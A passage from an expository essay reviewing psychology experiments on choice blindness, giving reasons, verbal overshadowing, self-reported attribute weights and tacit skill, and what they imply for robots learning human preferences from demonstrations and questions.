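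Johansson and colleagues asked 40 people to choose between pairs of faces, and sometimes used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. People explained their choice and rated the face they received, then chose again from the same pairs without any swaps. They repeated their original choice 93.3% of the time when there had been no swap, but only 56.6% of the time after one. At the end, they rated every face separately on a ten-point scale. The faces they had originally chosen scored 1.2 points higher than the rejected ones when there had been no swap, and only 0.2 points higher when there had been one.

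These figures include the swaps that people noticed. Among swaps that they didn't report noticing, they stuck to their original choice 43.8% of the time, so they more often chose the face they had first rejected. That suggests a larger effect, but it is a less reliable measure of what the swap did. People were probably less likely to notice a swap when they had only a weak preference between the two faces, and they would have been more likely to change their minds about those pairs anyway.

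A swap also gives people more time to look at the face they rejected, and people often come to like things more as they become familiar. The researchers tested this in a second experiment with 40 people. They used the card trick on half of them and openly gave the others either the chosen or the rejected face to look at for ten seconds. The table shows how often people in each group repeated their original choice.

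| | Received chosen face | Received rejected face | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card trick | 83.3% | 61.6% | 21.7 points |
| Looking only | 88.3% | 78.3% | 10.0 points |

Familiarity could still explain much of the effect, although Johansson and colleagues conclude that it cannot be the mechanism. The drop from looking alone was not statistically significant. The drop after the card trick was about 12 points larger, but each percentage comes from only 60 choices. If those choices are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −9 to 32 points.

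Another possible explanation is that some people noticed a swap, went along with it, and later chose the same face to avoid contradicting themselves. The researchers thought this unlikely, partly because swaps that people reported had a smaller effect on their later choices. But people who notice a swap and still explain why they chose the face have committed themselves to it, so they may well behave differently from people who report the swap and openly reject the face. The swaps affected later choices and ratings, but it's less clear how much of this was a real change in what people liked.

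Johansson and colleagues suggest that people infer what they like from what they believe they chose. Their experiment could not separate the effect of this belief from the effect of having to explain the choice, and giving reasons can by itself change what people choose.

### Preferences that form on the spot

Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, who ran the casino study of choosing and pricing bets, helped develop the theory of constructed preference. According to this theory, people form many of their preferences only when asked for them, using whatever comes to mind when they are asked. For example, naming a price in chips draws people's attention to how many chips each bet could win, which favours the riskier bet because its prize is larger.

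The card trick suggests that a constructed preference can also last beyond the question that produced it. But the people who received the faces they chose repeated 93.3% of their choices, which could mean that they had stable preferences to begin with. They might instead have formed preferences during the first round, or remembered which faces they picked a few minutes earlier. Consistency over such a short period cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

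In a Swedish survey on moral issues that were then in the news, people detected only half of the reversals of their own answers. Johansson and colleagues doubt that half the population has no views on such issues. They therefore find it hard to accept one defence that a believer in stable preferences could offer, that the trick shows nothing about preferences that matter because people have no real preference between two strangers' faces. Their argument is weaker if many of the people who said nothing had noticed the reversals, as happened with the colour photographs.

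People also seem harder to fool about things they know well or care about. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate detected about 85% of swaps. In another study, adults answered questions about their own rule-breaking, such as cheating in exams, and detected almost every change to their answers. Several experiments have found that people detect more changes to strong attitudes than to weak ones. The same person can therefore have both stable and constructed preferences. They may have preferred the same chocolate for twenty years but have no view about a new jam until they taste it.

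### When the robot's version becomes the preference

Someone who has never thought about whether a robot should carry a mug 20 or 30 centimetres from their laptop may come to prefer whichever distance they happened to demonstrate, because they believe they chose it. When the robot then carries the mug and asks whether that is right, its version may differ from theirs, as the swapped card differed from the chosen one. They may not notice the difference, or they may notice it, assume the robot has a reason for it, and say yes.

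None of these experiments involved robots, so they cannot tell us how often this would happen. They do show what a program would learn if it did. Suppose a program applies the noisily rational model to the second round of choices between faces, with β fixed at 1. When people had received the face they chose, they chose it again 93.3% of the time, so the program would put its reward above that of the rejected face by:

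ln(0.933 / 0.067) ≈ 2.6

After a swap, the figure of 56.6% gives:

ln(0.566 / 0.434) ≈ 0.27

The card trick has removed about 90% of the estimated preference. The model cannot represent this as a change, because it assumes the person's weights stay fixed while the robot learns them. A program that combined choices from before and after a swap would treat the disagreement between them as noise, and might rate the person as careless.

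A robot's early mistake could lead a person to behave in ways that seem to confirm it. Suppose a robot misreads the first demonstration and carries the mug at 20 centimetres when the person had moved it at 30. The person gets used to this and guides the arm at 20 centimetres the next time. The robot becomes more confident in its estimate, and its predictions of what the person will do become more accurate. This may do no harm if the person had no preference to begin with, since the robot now does what they like. But they could also come to like a path that is more likely to spill coffee on the keyboard.

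A designer could check for this with a test like the card trick, but without the deception. The robot would propose 20 centimetres to some people and 30 to others, at random, and later ask everyone to choose between the two. If people tend to choose the distance they were first offered, the proposal has helped to form their preference. If both groups choose 30 equally often, the proposal probably had little effect, and there is better reason to treat their choice as something they wanted before the robot asked.

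## How giving reasons changes a choice

In the face experiments, people explained their choices after making them. Timothy Wilson, who had run the stockings experiment with Nisbett, studied what happens when people work out their reasons before choosing. In two experiments, he and his colleagues found that this changed what people preferred, apparently for the worse. If the same thing happens when someone teaches a robot, asking them to explain what they want first could spoil their demonstration.

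### Strawberry jam

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 college students to rate five brands of strawberry jam. Experts had already ranked the jams. The five ranged from first place to somewhere in the forties, according to Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel's teaching guide to the experiment. After tasting the jams, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their major. Then everyone rated the jams.

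Newell and Shanks report in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* that the ratings of students who wrote about their major had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings. The correlation was only 0.11 for students who had analysed their reasons.

Wilson and Schooler also asked 243 students which courses they wanted to take. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups agreed less with expert opinion (here, evaluations by other students) than a control group did. Wilson and Schooler thought that analysing reasons made people focus on the wrong criteria, while evaluating every attribute made the courses seem more alike.

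### Posters to take home

Agreement with experts is a questionable standard for taste, since someone who is happy with a jam that experts dislike has lost nothing. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) raised this objection to the earlier work themselves in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, so they let people take something home and later asked whether they were still happy with it.

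In the experiment, 43 female undergraduates each looked at five posters. Two were reproductions of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh. The other three were humorous: a cartoon of animals in a hot-air balloon and two photographs of cats with captions such as "Gimme a Break". Half of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, after hearing that nobody would collect their answers. The rest wrote about their studies and career plans. All of them rated the posters from 1 to 9, and then the experimenter offered each woman one as a surprise gift. They chose alone, from bins of rolled-up posters, so the experimenter could not see which one they took.

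| | Average rating, no reasons | Average rating, reasons | Chose it, no reasons | Chose it, reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 6.62 | 5.50 | 33% | 23% |
| Monet | 7.48 | 6.59 | 62% | 41% |
| Balloon cartoon | 3.88 | 6.17 | 0% | 9% |
| Cat on a rope | 4.00 | 5.39 | 0% | 18% |
| Cat at a fence | 3.76 | 4.83 | 5% | 9% |

Of the 21 women who gave no reasons, 20 took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who gave reasons. This difference of 32 percentage points was statistically significant, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 7 to 53 points.

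About three and a half weeks later, a different experimenter reached 40 of the women by telephone. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it over the summer, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. With the answers on a common scale, women who had given no reasons averaged 0.26 and those who had given reasons averaged −0.26, a gap of roughly half a standard deviation. Just before choosing, the women who gave reasons had rated the poster they went on to take at least as highly as the others did, so they had not started out less happy with it.

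### Reasons that are easy to say

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people list whatever reasons sound plausible. Wilson and colleagues think that making such a list can change what people like. Someone who enjoys a Monet may find it easiest to say that a haystack is a dull subject and that some of the colours are unpleasant. They then adopt the attitude their list suggests. After a few weeks the list fades, they go back to judging pictures as they usually do, and they regret their choice.

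The women's answers fit this account. They gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them (1.95 per poster against 0.92), although women who gave no reasons mostly disliked those posters. For the paintings, the counts were closer, at 1.59 and 1.20. Wilson and colleagues also had an assistant score how much liking each woman's reasons expressed. Those scores correlated with her own ratings at an average of 0.93, so the women's ratings closely matched the reasons they gave.

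That correlation does not show whether the reasons or the liking came first, because a woman who already liked the balloons would also have written favourable things about them. But the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, and the group that gave reasons liked the humorous posters more, so giving reasons probably changed some of the ratings. Reasons and ratings also matched closely in the jam experiment, and the MIT Press Reader article suggests this may be because students expected the researchers to check whether they were consistent. In the poster experiment, Wilson and colleagues tried to prevent this by throwing the reasons in a bin in front of the women and having them put their ratings into a covered box.

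The researchers expect giving reasons to do no harm in two cases. The first is when the reasons people can easily state are the real ones, as with a can opener, which people like for a few obvious reasons. The second is when people give the wrong reasons but these happen to support what they already felt. The researchers also cite evidence that concentrating on a feeling, without trying to explain it, does not disrupt people's attitudes in the same way.

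### Were the choices really worse?

Satisfaction after a few weeks is a better standard than agreement with experts, but it has problems too. A joke about a cat may wear out faster than a painting. If so, women who took a humorous poster would become less satisfied even if they had preferred it all along. Some of these women may also have had no settled preference to return to, and constructed one when they saw the posters. Wilson and colleagues did not measure what each woman liked before she gave reasons, but inferred it from the women who gave none.

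Among women who took a painting, those who had given reasons were less satisfied than those who had not, with averages of −0.10 and 0.23. The idea that a poster's joke wore out doesn't explain this difference. Nor does the simplest version of the researchers' theory, in which giving reasons leads to regret mainly when it leads someone to take the wrong poster. Some of the women who gave reasons may have switched from one painting to the other. The averages come from only 14 and 19 women, so the difference may also be due to chance.

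The effect may be weaker in people who know the subject well. Among women who had taken fewer art courses, those who gave reasons rated the paintings 5.56 on average and the humorous posters 6.08, while those who did not give reasons rated them 7.39 and 3.63. Among women who had taken more courses, giving reasons made much less difference to the ratings (6.50 with reasons and 6.25 without for the paintings, 4.97 and 4.17 for the humorous posters) and barely affected later satisfaction. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject have more consistent beliefs about it, so whichever reasons they think of will support the same judgment. An earlier study by Wilson and others found a similar pattern in political attitudes.

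The poster evidence for this is weak, however. Only 35 women reported their art courses, and the more and less knowledgeable women did not differ statistically significantly in either ratings or satisfaction. One test was significant, but it compared the less knowledgeable women who gave reasons with all the other women together, so it cannot show that knowledge protected anyone.

Another weakness of the jam experiment is that most of the students tasted all five jams before writing about any of them, so they may have been explaining a fading or muddled memory of the taste. The MIT Press Reader article cites a footnote in the original study about five people who gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts. Five people are too few to prove much, but this would be easy to test.

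Neither experiment seems to have had a large direct replication. Tordesillas and Chaiken (1999), in *Thinking too much or too little*, returned to the choice of college courses but modified the procedure to study how the effect works.

Researchers have more thoroughly tested a related, bolder claim, that people choose better after being distracted than after deliberating. In one early study, people read about several fictional cars. Of those who then solved anagrams before choosing, 60% picked the best car, compared with 25% of those who spent the time thinking about the choice. Many other researchers could not reproduce this, and an experiment with almost 400 people found no advantage in being distracted. Some later studies also asked people how important each attribute was to them. Most people chose the car that their own answers predicted, whether or not they had deliberated. The cars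 in these studies were described by attributes such as mileage and boot space, which are already in words. Thinking about such attributes may do no harm, as with the can opener.

### Describing a face

Because taste has no agreed right answer, it is hard to say that giving reasons damaged anyone's judgement. In an experiment published in 1990, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler tested face recognition, which does have a right answer. People watched a video of a staged bank robbery. Twenty minutes later, some described the robber while others listed US states and their capitals. Those who described him were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up. The researchers called this effect verbal overshadowing.

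In *Registered Replication Report* (2014), Alogna and colleagues repeated this work in many laboratories, following a preregistered plan. In the first round, they accidentally used different timing from the 1990 experiment. People described the robber immediately after the video and saw the line-up 20 minutes later. In *Turning the Lens* (2014), Schooler says that he noticed this only after approving the plan, and that the team agreed to run a second round before anyone had analysed the results.

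Describing the robber reduced correct identifications by 4 percentage points in the first round and 16 in the second, which used the original timing. The effect is therefore real, but it was smaller than in the original experiment and depended heavily on when people gave the description. Schooler notes that people in the second round both waited longer before describing the face and saw the line-up immediately afterwards. Either difference could have caused the larger effect.

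A person can fail to pick out the robber because they no longer recognise him, or because they have become reluctant to pick anyone. To tell which, researchers need to show some people a line-up without the robber in it. Holdstock, Dalton and colleagues (2022), in *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses*, did this with 1,000 people aged 18 to 30 and 1,000 aged 60 or over. In both age groups, describing the robber made people less likely to identify him correctly. It made them more cautious, but no worse at telling him apart from innocent people.

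Holdstock and colleagues summarise an earlier study, by a different Wilson and colleagues, which did find that people became worse at telling the faces apart when they gave the description after a delay. Those descriptions contained fewer details that distinguished the robber and more that fitted everyone in the line-up. This resembles the proposed explanation for the posters, in which people rely on what they managed to say and neglect what they left out. But the two studies had different results on whether recognition got worse at all.

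### Asking before or after a demonstration

None of these experiments involved a robot or a demonstrated task, but giving reasons could alter a demonstration too. Suppose that before guiding a robot's arm, someone must explain how they want it to carry their coffee. They say that the mug should stay upright and away from the laptop. They also like the arm to slow down as it approaches their hand, but they have never put this into words. They may concentrate on the two rules they have just stated and move the arm at the same speed all the way. The recording would then contain the preferences they had already stated and omit the one that the robot needed a demonstration to learn.

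If giving reasons first shapes what a person then demonstrates, their words and demonstration would match, and a designer might wrongly treat them as independent evidence of the same preference. If the designer asks for reasons only after the demonstration, the reasons cannot have affected the recording, but they could still be mistaken and could affect any further demonstrations.

The poster choices give a rough idea of how much a program's conclusions could depend on the order. Suppose it applies the noisily rational model, with β fixed at 1, and treats the two paintings as equally good and the three humorous posters as equally good. The estimated advantage of a painting, θ, is then:

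No reasons: (2/3) × exp(θ) = 20/1, so θ ≈ 3.4

Reasons: (2/3) × exp(θ) = 14/8, so θ ≈ 1.0

The 2/3 comes from the choice of two paintings and three humorous posters. The first estimate is imprecise because it depends on a single woman who took a humorous poster. Still, the program would infer that the women who gave reasons cared much less about having a painting, and their choices alone would not show that they would be less satisfied a few weeks later.

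A robot can still talk to people before they demonstrate. When Merker and colleagues named a feature that people had neglected, those people's next demonstrations improved on average. People can follow a request to pay attention to the distance from the laptop without explaining their taste. Long checklists may be riskier. Bond and colleagues found that a list helped people recognise objectives they had missed. But the students who evaluated every attribute of every course agreed less with expert opinion.

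A robot could also ask which of two movements feels better, without asking why. If it needs reasons, it could wait a while after hearing them before recording another demonstration. The experiments don't establish how long it should wait, because the women's original tastes seem to have returned within a few weeks, but the researchers did not check sooner.

Researchers could test whether the order matters by asking half of a group for reasons before they demonstrate and the other half afterwards. Each person would then live with a robot trained on their own demonstration and say a few weeks later how satisfied they were. The participants should include people who have never used a robot arm. Even if knowledge protects people, someone who has carried coffee all their life may still be vulnerable, because they know very little about how they like a machine to carry it.

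## People who reported their own priorities accurately

The women who explained their taste in posters had to come up with the reasons themselves, and nobody could check whether those reasons were true. Checking is easier if researchers describe each option by a short list of attributes and ask people to choose repeatedly, because the choices reveal each person's attribute weights, or how much each attribute counts in their decisions. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) did this in five studies with 1,144 people in the United States, reported in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Many participants knew their own weights well.

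### A hundred choices between homes

Participants made 100 choices, each between two homes to rent. A table described both homes by nine attributes, including size, kitchen quality and the amount of traffic nearby. Participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice, so that they would read the table. The researchers told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not tell them that they would have to report on it.

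Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute, on a scale from "Didn't care about it at all" to "It completely determined my choices". They also ticked the attributes they had cared about and picked the one they had used most. Everyone saw the same pairs of homes in the first study, while each person saw a different set in the second. In a third study, people chose between real films using other viewers' ratings of attributes such as plot, dialogue and cinematography. They then had to watch the trailer for one of the films they had chosen.

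Morris and colleagues estimated each person's weights by fitting the noisily rational model to their choices. With only two options, homes A and B, the formula from the mug example becomes:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V_A − V_B)))

V is a home's total score, the weighted sum of its attributes. Each attribute runs from 0 at its lowest level to 1 at its highest, and each weight lies between −1 and 1. Suppose homes range from 1,000 to 3,000 square feet. Home A has 2,000 and home B has 1,600, so they score 0.5 and 0.3 for size. Home A has the worse kitchen, scoring 0.25 against 0.75, and β is 4. Someone who gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20 will choose home A 55% of the time, compared with 21% for someone with those weights reversed. A single choice of home A therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the first set of weights by about 2.6. A hundred choices can narrow the weights down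 much further.

Many people use shortcuts instead of adding everything up like this. Some decide based on a single attribute. Others treat every attribute they care about as equally important, or notice only which home is better on each attribute and ignore by how much. These shortcuts and their combinations, together with full weighing, give six methods of choosing. The researchers fitted all six to each person's choices, estimated how probable each method was, and averaged the weights, counting the more probable methods more heavily. In tests on simulated choosers, this procedure identified the right shortcuts more than 80% of the time and recovered the weights almost perfectly.

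### How well people knew their weights

For each person, Morris and colleagues calculated the correlation between the nine weights the person reported and the nine the program had fitted. The table gives the average correlations.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
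| Each person's three heaviest attributes only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Named the fully correct method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The correlations for homes remained high when the researchers left out people who had used only one attribute. About half of the people choosing homes had done so, and they could get a perfect correlation by naming that attribute, which most of them could do. The correlations also remained high when the researchers counted only each person's three heaviest attributes, to check whether people scored well by knowing what they had ignored rather than what they had used. The results for films were weaker on every measure of the weights.

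People knew less about how they had combined the attributes. The rate of 35% to 47% is well above the one in six expected from guessing among the six methods, but most people still got some part of their method wrong.

The researchers also described the home study to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. On average, the scientists expected a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Senior faculty were furthest off, with an average of 0.32. But the scientists correctly predicted that about 36% of people would identify their method.

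Individual accuracy varied widely around these averages, from almost perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues tried to predict who would be accurate using reasoning ability, attention, experience with renting or films, and questionnaires about how well people understand themselves, but none of these worked. A robot that asked its owner how well they know their own mind would therefore learn little about whether to trust their other answers.

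### Watching someone else choose

Nisbett and Wilson had argued that accurate reports are evidence of introspection only if an outsider could not do as well, so Morris and colleagues recruited outsiders. Each observer saw every choice that one earlier participant had made, pressed the same button, and then reported what they thought that person's weights were. The researchers paid observers, but not the original participants, more for more accurate answers. The observers' average correlation was still lower than the original participants', by 0.17 for homes (about 0.63) and by 0.25 for films (about 0.32).

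The choosers therefore knew something that was not obvious from their choices or from common beliefs about homes. They may have known it through introspection or from general knowledge about themselves, such as that they would hate to live somewhere small. Morris and colleagues think general self-knowledge is probably not the whole explanation, because people with more experience of renting were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser demographically. Neither point is very strong, since someone can know that they hate small homes without having rented many, and two people of the same age and sex can want very different homes. A robot could use a person's answer about their priorities whichever way the person knew it.

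The study cannot show that a person's own report is better than anything a machine could infer from their behaviour. The observers were doing by eye what inverse reinforcement learning does by calculation. The program worked from the same choices that the observers saw, and its weights were the standard for judging everyone else, so it was perfect by definition. The observers' scores show that people find it hard to extract weights from 100 choices, even when the information is there.

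A fairer test would compare how well the weights people report and the weights fitted to their choices predict new choices. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) made this comparison in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*. They asked 239 people to make 14 choices, each among three homes described by six attributes, and then to state what percentage of their decision had depended on each attribute. The same people repeated this with new homes a day or two later.

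| | First day's choices predicted | Second day's choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fitted to first day's choices | 92.9% | 83.6% |
| Weights stated on first day | 82.5% | 81.5% |

Guessing would have been right a third of the time. The fitted weights were more accurate by about ten percentage points on the choices used to fit them, but by only two on new choices. Most of the larger lead must have come from quirks of the first day's choices that did not recur.

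The comparison slightly favours the stated weights, because the researchers still used people's choices to work out which levels of an attribute each person preferred, such as a large or small garden. A program would also do better learning from 100 choices than from 14. But a robot's owner is more likely to put up with six questions than with 100 choices, where the seven-second waits alone would take almost 12 minutes.

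### Why earlier studies found less

Psychologists had been comparing stated and fitted weights for decades. Slovic and Lichtenstein, who ran the casino study of bets, reviewed the early work in 1971. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, cite that review among the evidence that the two sets of weights agree only partly. However, John and Edwards (1978), in *Subjective versus statistical importance weights*, compared different kinds of weight estimates with "true" weights derived from data, and considered their results strong evidence that people are aware of their own cognitive processes.

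Most of the early studies estimated the "real" weights by linear regression, which assumes that a person multiplies the size of each difference between the options by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of their participants chose in this way. The assumption can make an accurate report look wrong. Suppose someone cares equally about a home's size, kitchen and traffic, and chooses whichever home is better on more of them. Home A is larger by half the range. Home B has a slightly better kitchen and slightly less traffic, each by a tenth of the range, so the person chooses home B. A researcher who assumes that they added up the differences can explain this choice only if size counts for less than 0.4 times as much as each of the other attributes. If the person then correctly says that all three mattered equally, the researcher will record the report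 as a mistake.

Cash and Oppenheimer add that the early studies often required more than 100 judgements, which is tiring and may push people into deciding on one attribute. Morris and colleagues' study has the same problem, since they asked for 100 choices and found that half of the people choosing homes decided on one attribute. People who adopt a simple rule to get through a long task can easily report it, but may not use it when they look for somewhere to live. Other flaws in the early studies would have made people look more accurate than they were. For example, averaging weights over a whole sample lets individual errors cancel out.

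### Parents choosing schools

Even with modern methods, the weights people state do not always correlate highly with the weights fitted to their choices. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, asked people to choose between sets of three imaginary high schools, described by attributes such as graduation rate, test results and parents' ratings. The average correlation was 0.52 in a general sample and 0.54 among 202 parents of high-school-aged children. If the parents had chosen by the weights they stated, they would have picked a different school in 16% of the choices. Cash and Oppenheimer conclude that parents have limited knowledge of their own priorities.

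When the researchers added an overall grade for each school, people relied on it more than they realised. Its average fitted weight was between 12% and 17% across versions of the experiment, while its average stated weight was between 6% and 12%.

Cash and Oppenheimer describe correlations of 0.40 to 0.70 as typical of earlier research. By that standard, their own correlations are unremarkable, and the correlations for homes in Morris and colleagues' studies are unusually high. But those earlier studies compared different ways of measuring weights and were not necessarily designed to test self-knowledge.

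The school study also measured something different from the study by Morris and colleagues, who asked whether each person knew which attributes mattered more to them than others. Cash and Oppenheimer took one attribute at a time and asked whether the people who said they gave it more weight than other people did were right. The same answers can score very differently on the two measures. Suppose three people choosing homes actually give price 50%, 55% and 60% of the weight. All three give size 30% and the garden the rest. They state 60%, 55% and 50% for price, and again 30% for size and the rest for the garden. For each person, the correlation between stated and actual weights is above 0.99, because the three attributes are in the right order and roughly the right proportions. Across people, the correlation for price is −1, because the more weight a person actually gives price, the less they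 say they give it.

For a robot, the comparison between people may be the more useful of the two. A manufacturer could set the robot to what most people want, and its owner's answers would then be useful only if they showed how the owner differs from most people. Morris and colleagues' study suggests that people's answers can show this. Observers who knew what people generally want from a home, and had also seen the person's choices, were still less accurate than the choosers' own reports.

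Even perfect self-knowledge would not have produced a correlation of 1 in the school study, because 14 choices give only a rough estimate of someone's weights. Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who followed their stated weights exactly, and the average correlations were 0.79 for the general sample and 0.77 for the parents. The real correlations were well below these, but the simulation left out lapses of attention. A real parent who knew their weights perfectly but occasionally misread the table would score lower than the simulated parents.

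The home study gives an idea of how much this inconsistency matters. The weights fitted to people's choices on the two days had an average correlation of only 0.47, while the weights they stated had one of 0.76. Two measures cannot agree with each other very well if each is unsteady. By a standard formula, the most we should expect is:

√(0.47 × 0.76) ≈ 0.60

The actual correlation between stated and fitted weights was 0.54 on the first day and 0.53 on the second. A rough calculation from averages suggests that unsteady measurements account for much of the apparent lack of self-knowledge. Cash and Oppenheimer think that people applied their preferences inconsistently, because simulated people who applied theirs consistently produced a correlation of 0.75 between the two days. If they are right, people's stated priorities may be a steadier guide than a small number of choices. But people may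 have given similar answers on the second day because they remembered their answers from the first.

### Attributes nobody listed

Morris and colleagues gave participants a table that named everything that could matter, apart from accidents of presentation. People rarely have this help, and the business students in Bond and colleagues' study thought of fewer than half of their own objectives before they saw a list. Someone who can accurately weigh listed attributes therefore may not have been able to produce the list. Telling participants to watch how they were choosing may also have helped. A household robot would also have to deal with the kinds of people Morris and colleagues excluded, who made up between 16% and 22% of recruits in each of these three studies. Reasons for exclusion included inattention, misunderstanding the questions and giving contradictory answers about which level of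 an attribute they preferred.

The study could not have detected an effect of position like the one that influenced the stockings shoppers. Morris and colleagues randomised the positions of the two homes and excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80% of the time. Their models would have treated a milder habit of choosing the right-hand home as noise, and their questions covered only the attributes in the table. The renters may have been right about kitchens, and the shoppers wrong about position, simply because only the renters were asked about things they had been considering.

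Fitted weights are also limited as a standard of truth. Morris and colleagues point out that errors in their models would usually make people look less accurate than they are, and they treat their figures as lower bounds. This is reasonable for random errors. But a person's report can perfectly match the weights fitted to their choices from a table, and both can still be a poor guide to which home would suit them. The researchers acknowledge that people may use different weights in real life.

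The study does not yet seem to have a published reply. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) applied a similar test to language models and found that, after training, they could report how much weight they gave each factor about as accurately as people do.

Chen and colleagues ran a closer test of unlisted attributes, using data on what people want from AI assistants. In a survey, 1,396 people rated how important seven attributes were to them, such as being factual, creative or safe. They then held several conversations, in which up to four language models answered the same opening message, and scored each answer. Chen and colleagues compared the scores with measurable features of the text. Features the survey had not asked about, such as an answer's length and formatting, were at least as strongly associated with the scores as the measures designed to match the seven attributes.

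People could still have been right about what they wanted, since a longer answer may be more informative and counting particular words is a crude way to measure whether an answer is factual. When Chen and colleagues instead measured each attribute by other participants' impressions of the models, people who said they valued an attribute did tend to prefer models that others considered strong on it. The survey answers accurately reflected the qualities people perceived, but gave little indication of what the text of an answer should look like.

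Concrete requests were more informative. People who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their scores, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation, and people who asked for longer answers gave it more. Still, information about a person improved predictions of their other choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of people in general. Most people had only about six conversations, too few to estimate their weights well.

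For the mug on the desk, the robot could learn a person's preferences quickly by asking, if someone has already identified the features that matter. In Hwang and colleagues' simulation, five questions, one for each feature, would identify any of the 242 preferences. But nobody in these studies judged a movement or a touch, and a list of features could omit how fast an arm approaches a person's hand, just as the length of an answer was omitted. If the robot asks, "Should I stay further from the laptop?" is probably a better question than "How important is safety to you?", because the answer describes something the robot can do.

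## Pilots and plant operators: skill that can be shown but not explained

The people who chose between homes had a table with every attribute described in words, but a cyclist has no such description of how to keep their balance. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, argued that people know things they cannot tell, especially when it comes to skills. He could say that he knew how to ride a bicycle, but not how he stayed upright.

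Polanyi thought that people can describe what they focus on, but often not what they rely on to focus on it. For example, a cyclist watches the road while relying on the feel of the handlebars. He also thought that focusing entirely on one of these details destroys its meaning, much as describing a robber made witnesses less likely to pick him out. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", the remark that Nisbett and Wilson reversed. Such knowledge is now called tacit knowledge.

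Engineers ran into this problem in the 1970s and 1980s when they built expert systems, which are programs that make decisions by following a human specialist's rules. Specialists could do the job but often struggled to state the rules, or left out steps that had become automatic. Interviewing them was so slow that engineers called it the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. One alternative was to record specialists at work and use a program to derive the rules from the recordings.

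Skills like these seem to offer the best argument for showing a robot what to do instead of telling it. The argument depends on whether people really can't describe what they know, and whether a program that copies a skill has also learned what the person wants.

### Running a sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, tested whether people who learn to control a system also learn to answer questions about it. In one task, people ran a simulated sugar factory by deciding how many workers to employ on each turn. The output followed a short equation, which nobody told them:

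output = 2 × workers − previous output

Output was measured in thousands of tons and workers in hundreds, both on a scale from 1 to 12. On about two-thirds of turns, the program also moved the output up or down by 1,000 tons at random. The target was 9,000 tons, and anything from 8,000 to 10,000 counted as a success.

This is harder than it looks because each output depends on the previous one. Suppose there are no random changes, the factory has just produced 6,000 tons, and the manager keeps employing 900 workers. Output jumps to 12,000 tons, falls back to 6,000, and keeps alternating. A manager who knew the equation could use a simple rule: take the number halfway between the last output and the target, and employ a tenth as many workers. If the last output was 5,000 tons and the target is 9,000, for example, 700 workers would produce exactly the target.

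With practice, people hit the target more often, but they got no better at answering written questions about the system. Between two sets of turns, Berry and Broadbent gave one group a verbal description of how the system worked. This group then answered more questions correctly than people without the description, but controlled the system no better. People who were better at controlling the system tended to be worse at answering the questions.

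Dienes and Berry (1997) still cited this experiment as evidence that people can learn to reach and hold a target without being able to describe freely how to do it. But these people were hardly experts. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, repeated the sugar task with 38 students, who hit the target on an average of 7.6 of their first 30 turns and about 9 of their next 30. The improvement was not statistically significant, and their scores were somewhat lower than in the original experiment. If the random changes go up and down equally often, someone who chose the number of workers at random would hit the target on three or four turns out of 30, while someone who followed the halfway rule would hit it on about 25.

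The students could also say a little about the factory. In six of the questions, they had to predict the factory's next output from a given output and a new number of workers. They got 2.4 of these right on average, counting answers within 1,000 tons as correct, while random guessing would have got at most 1.5. So they had learned a little about controlling the factory and could report a little of what they knew, which is a less striking result than a skill that nobody can put into words.

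### Whether the questions missed what people knew

Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, argued that experiments like this had not established unconscious learning. (Shanks and Newell later questioned the stockings experiment.) Shanks and St. John said the questions in such an experiment must be about the information people are actually using, and must be sensitive enough to bring out everything people consciously know.

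An older experiment shows how researchers can ask about the wrong information. In the 1950s, psychologists asked people to say whatever words came to mind, and murmured "umhmm" after every plural noun. People said more plural nouns but couldn't say what prompted the murmur. In 1961, Dulany showed that they had knowingly followed a different rule, which was to stay with the same kind of thing. Someone who got an "umhmm" for "emeralds" would go on to "rubies", another plural noun.

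The same could be true of the sugar factory. Someone might learn that 800 workers is a good choice after an output of 7,000 tons, and knowing this is enough to hit the target. They would still not know what 1,100 workers would produce after an output of 3,000 tons, because they have had no reason to try it.

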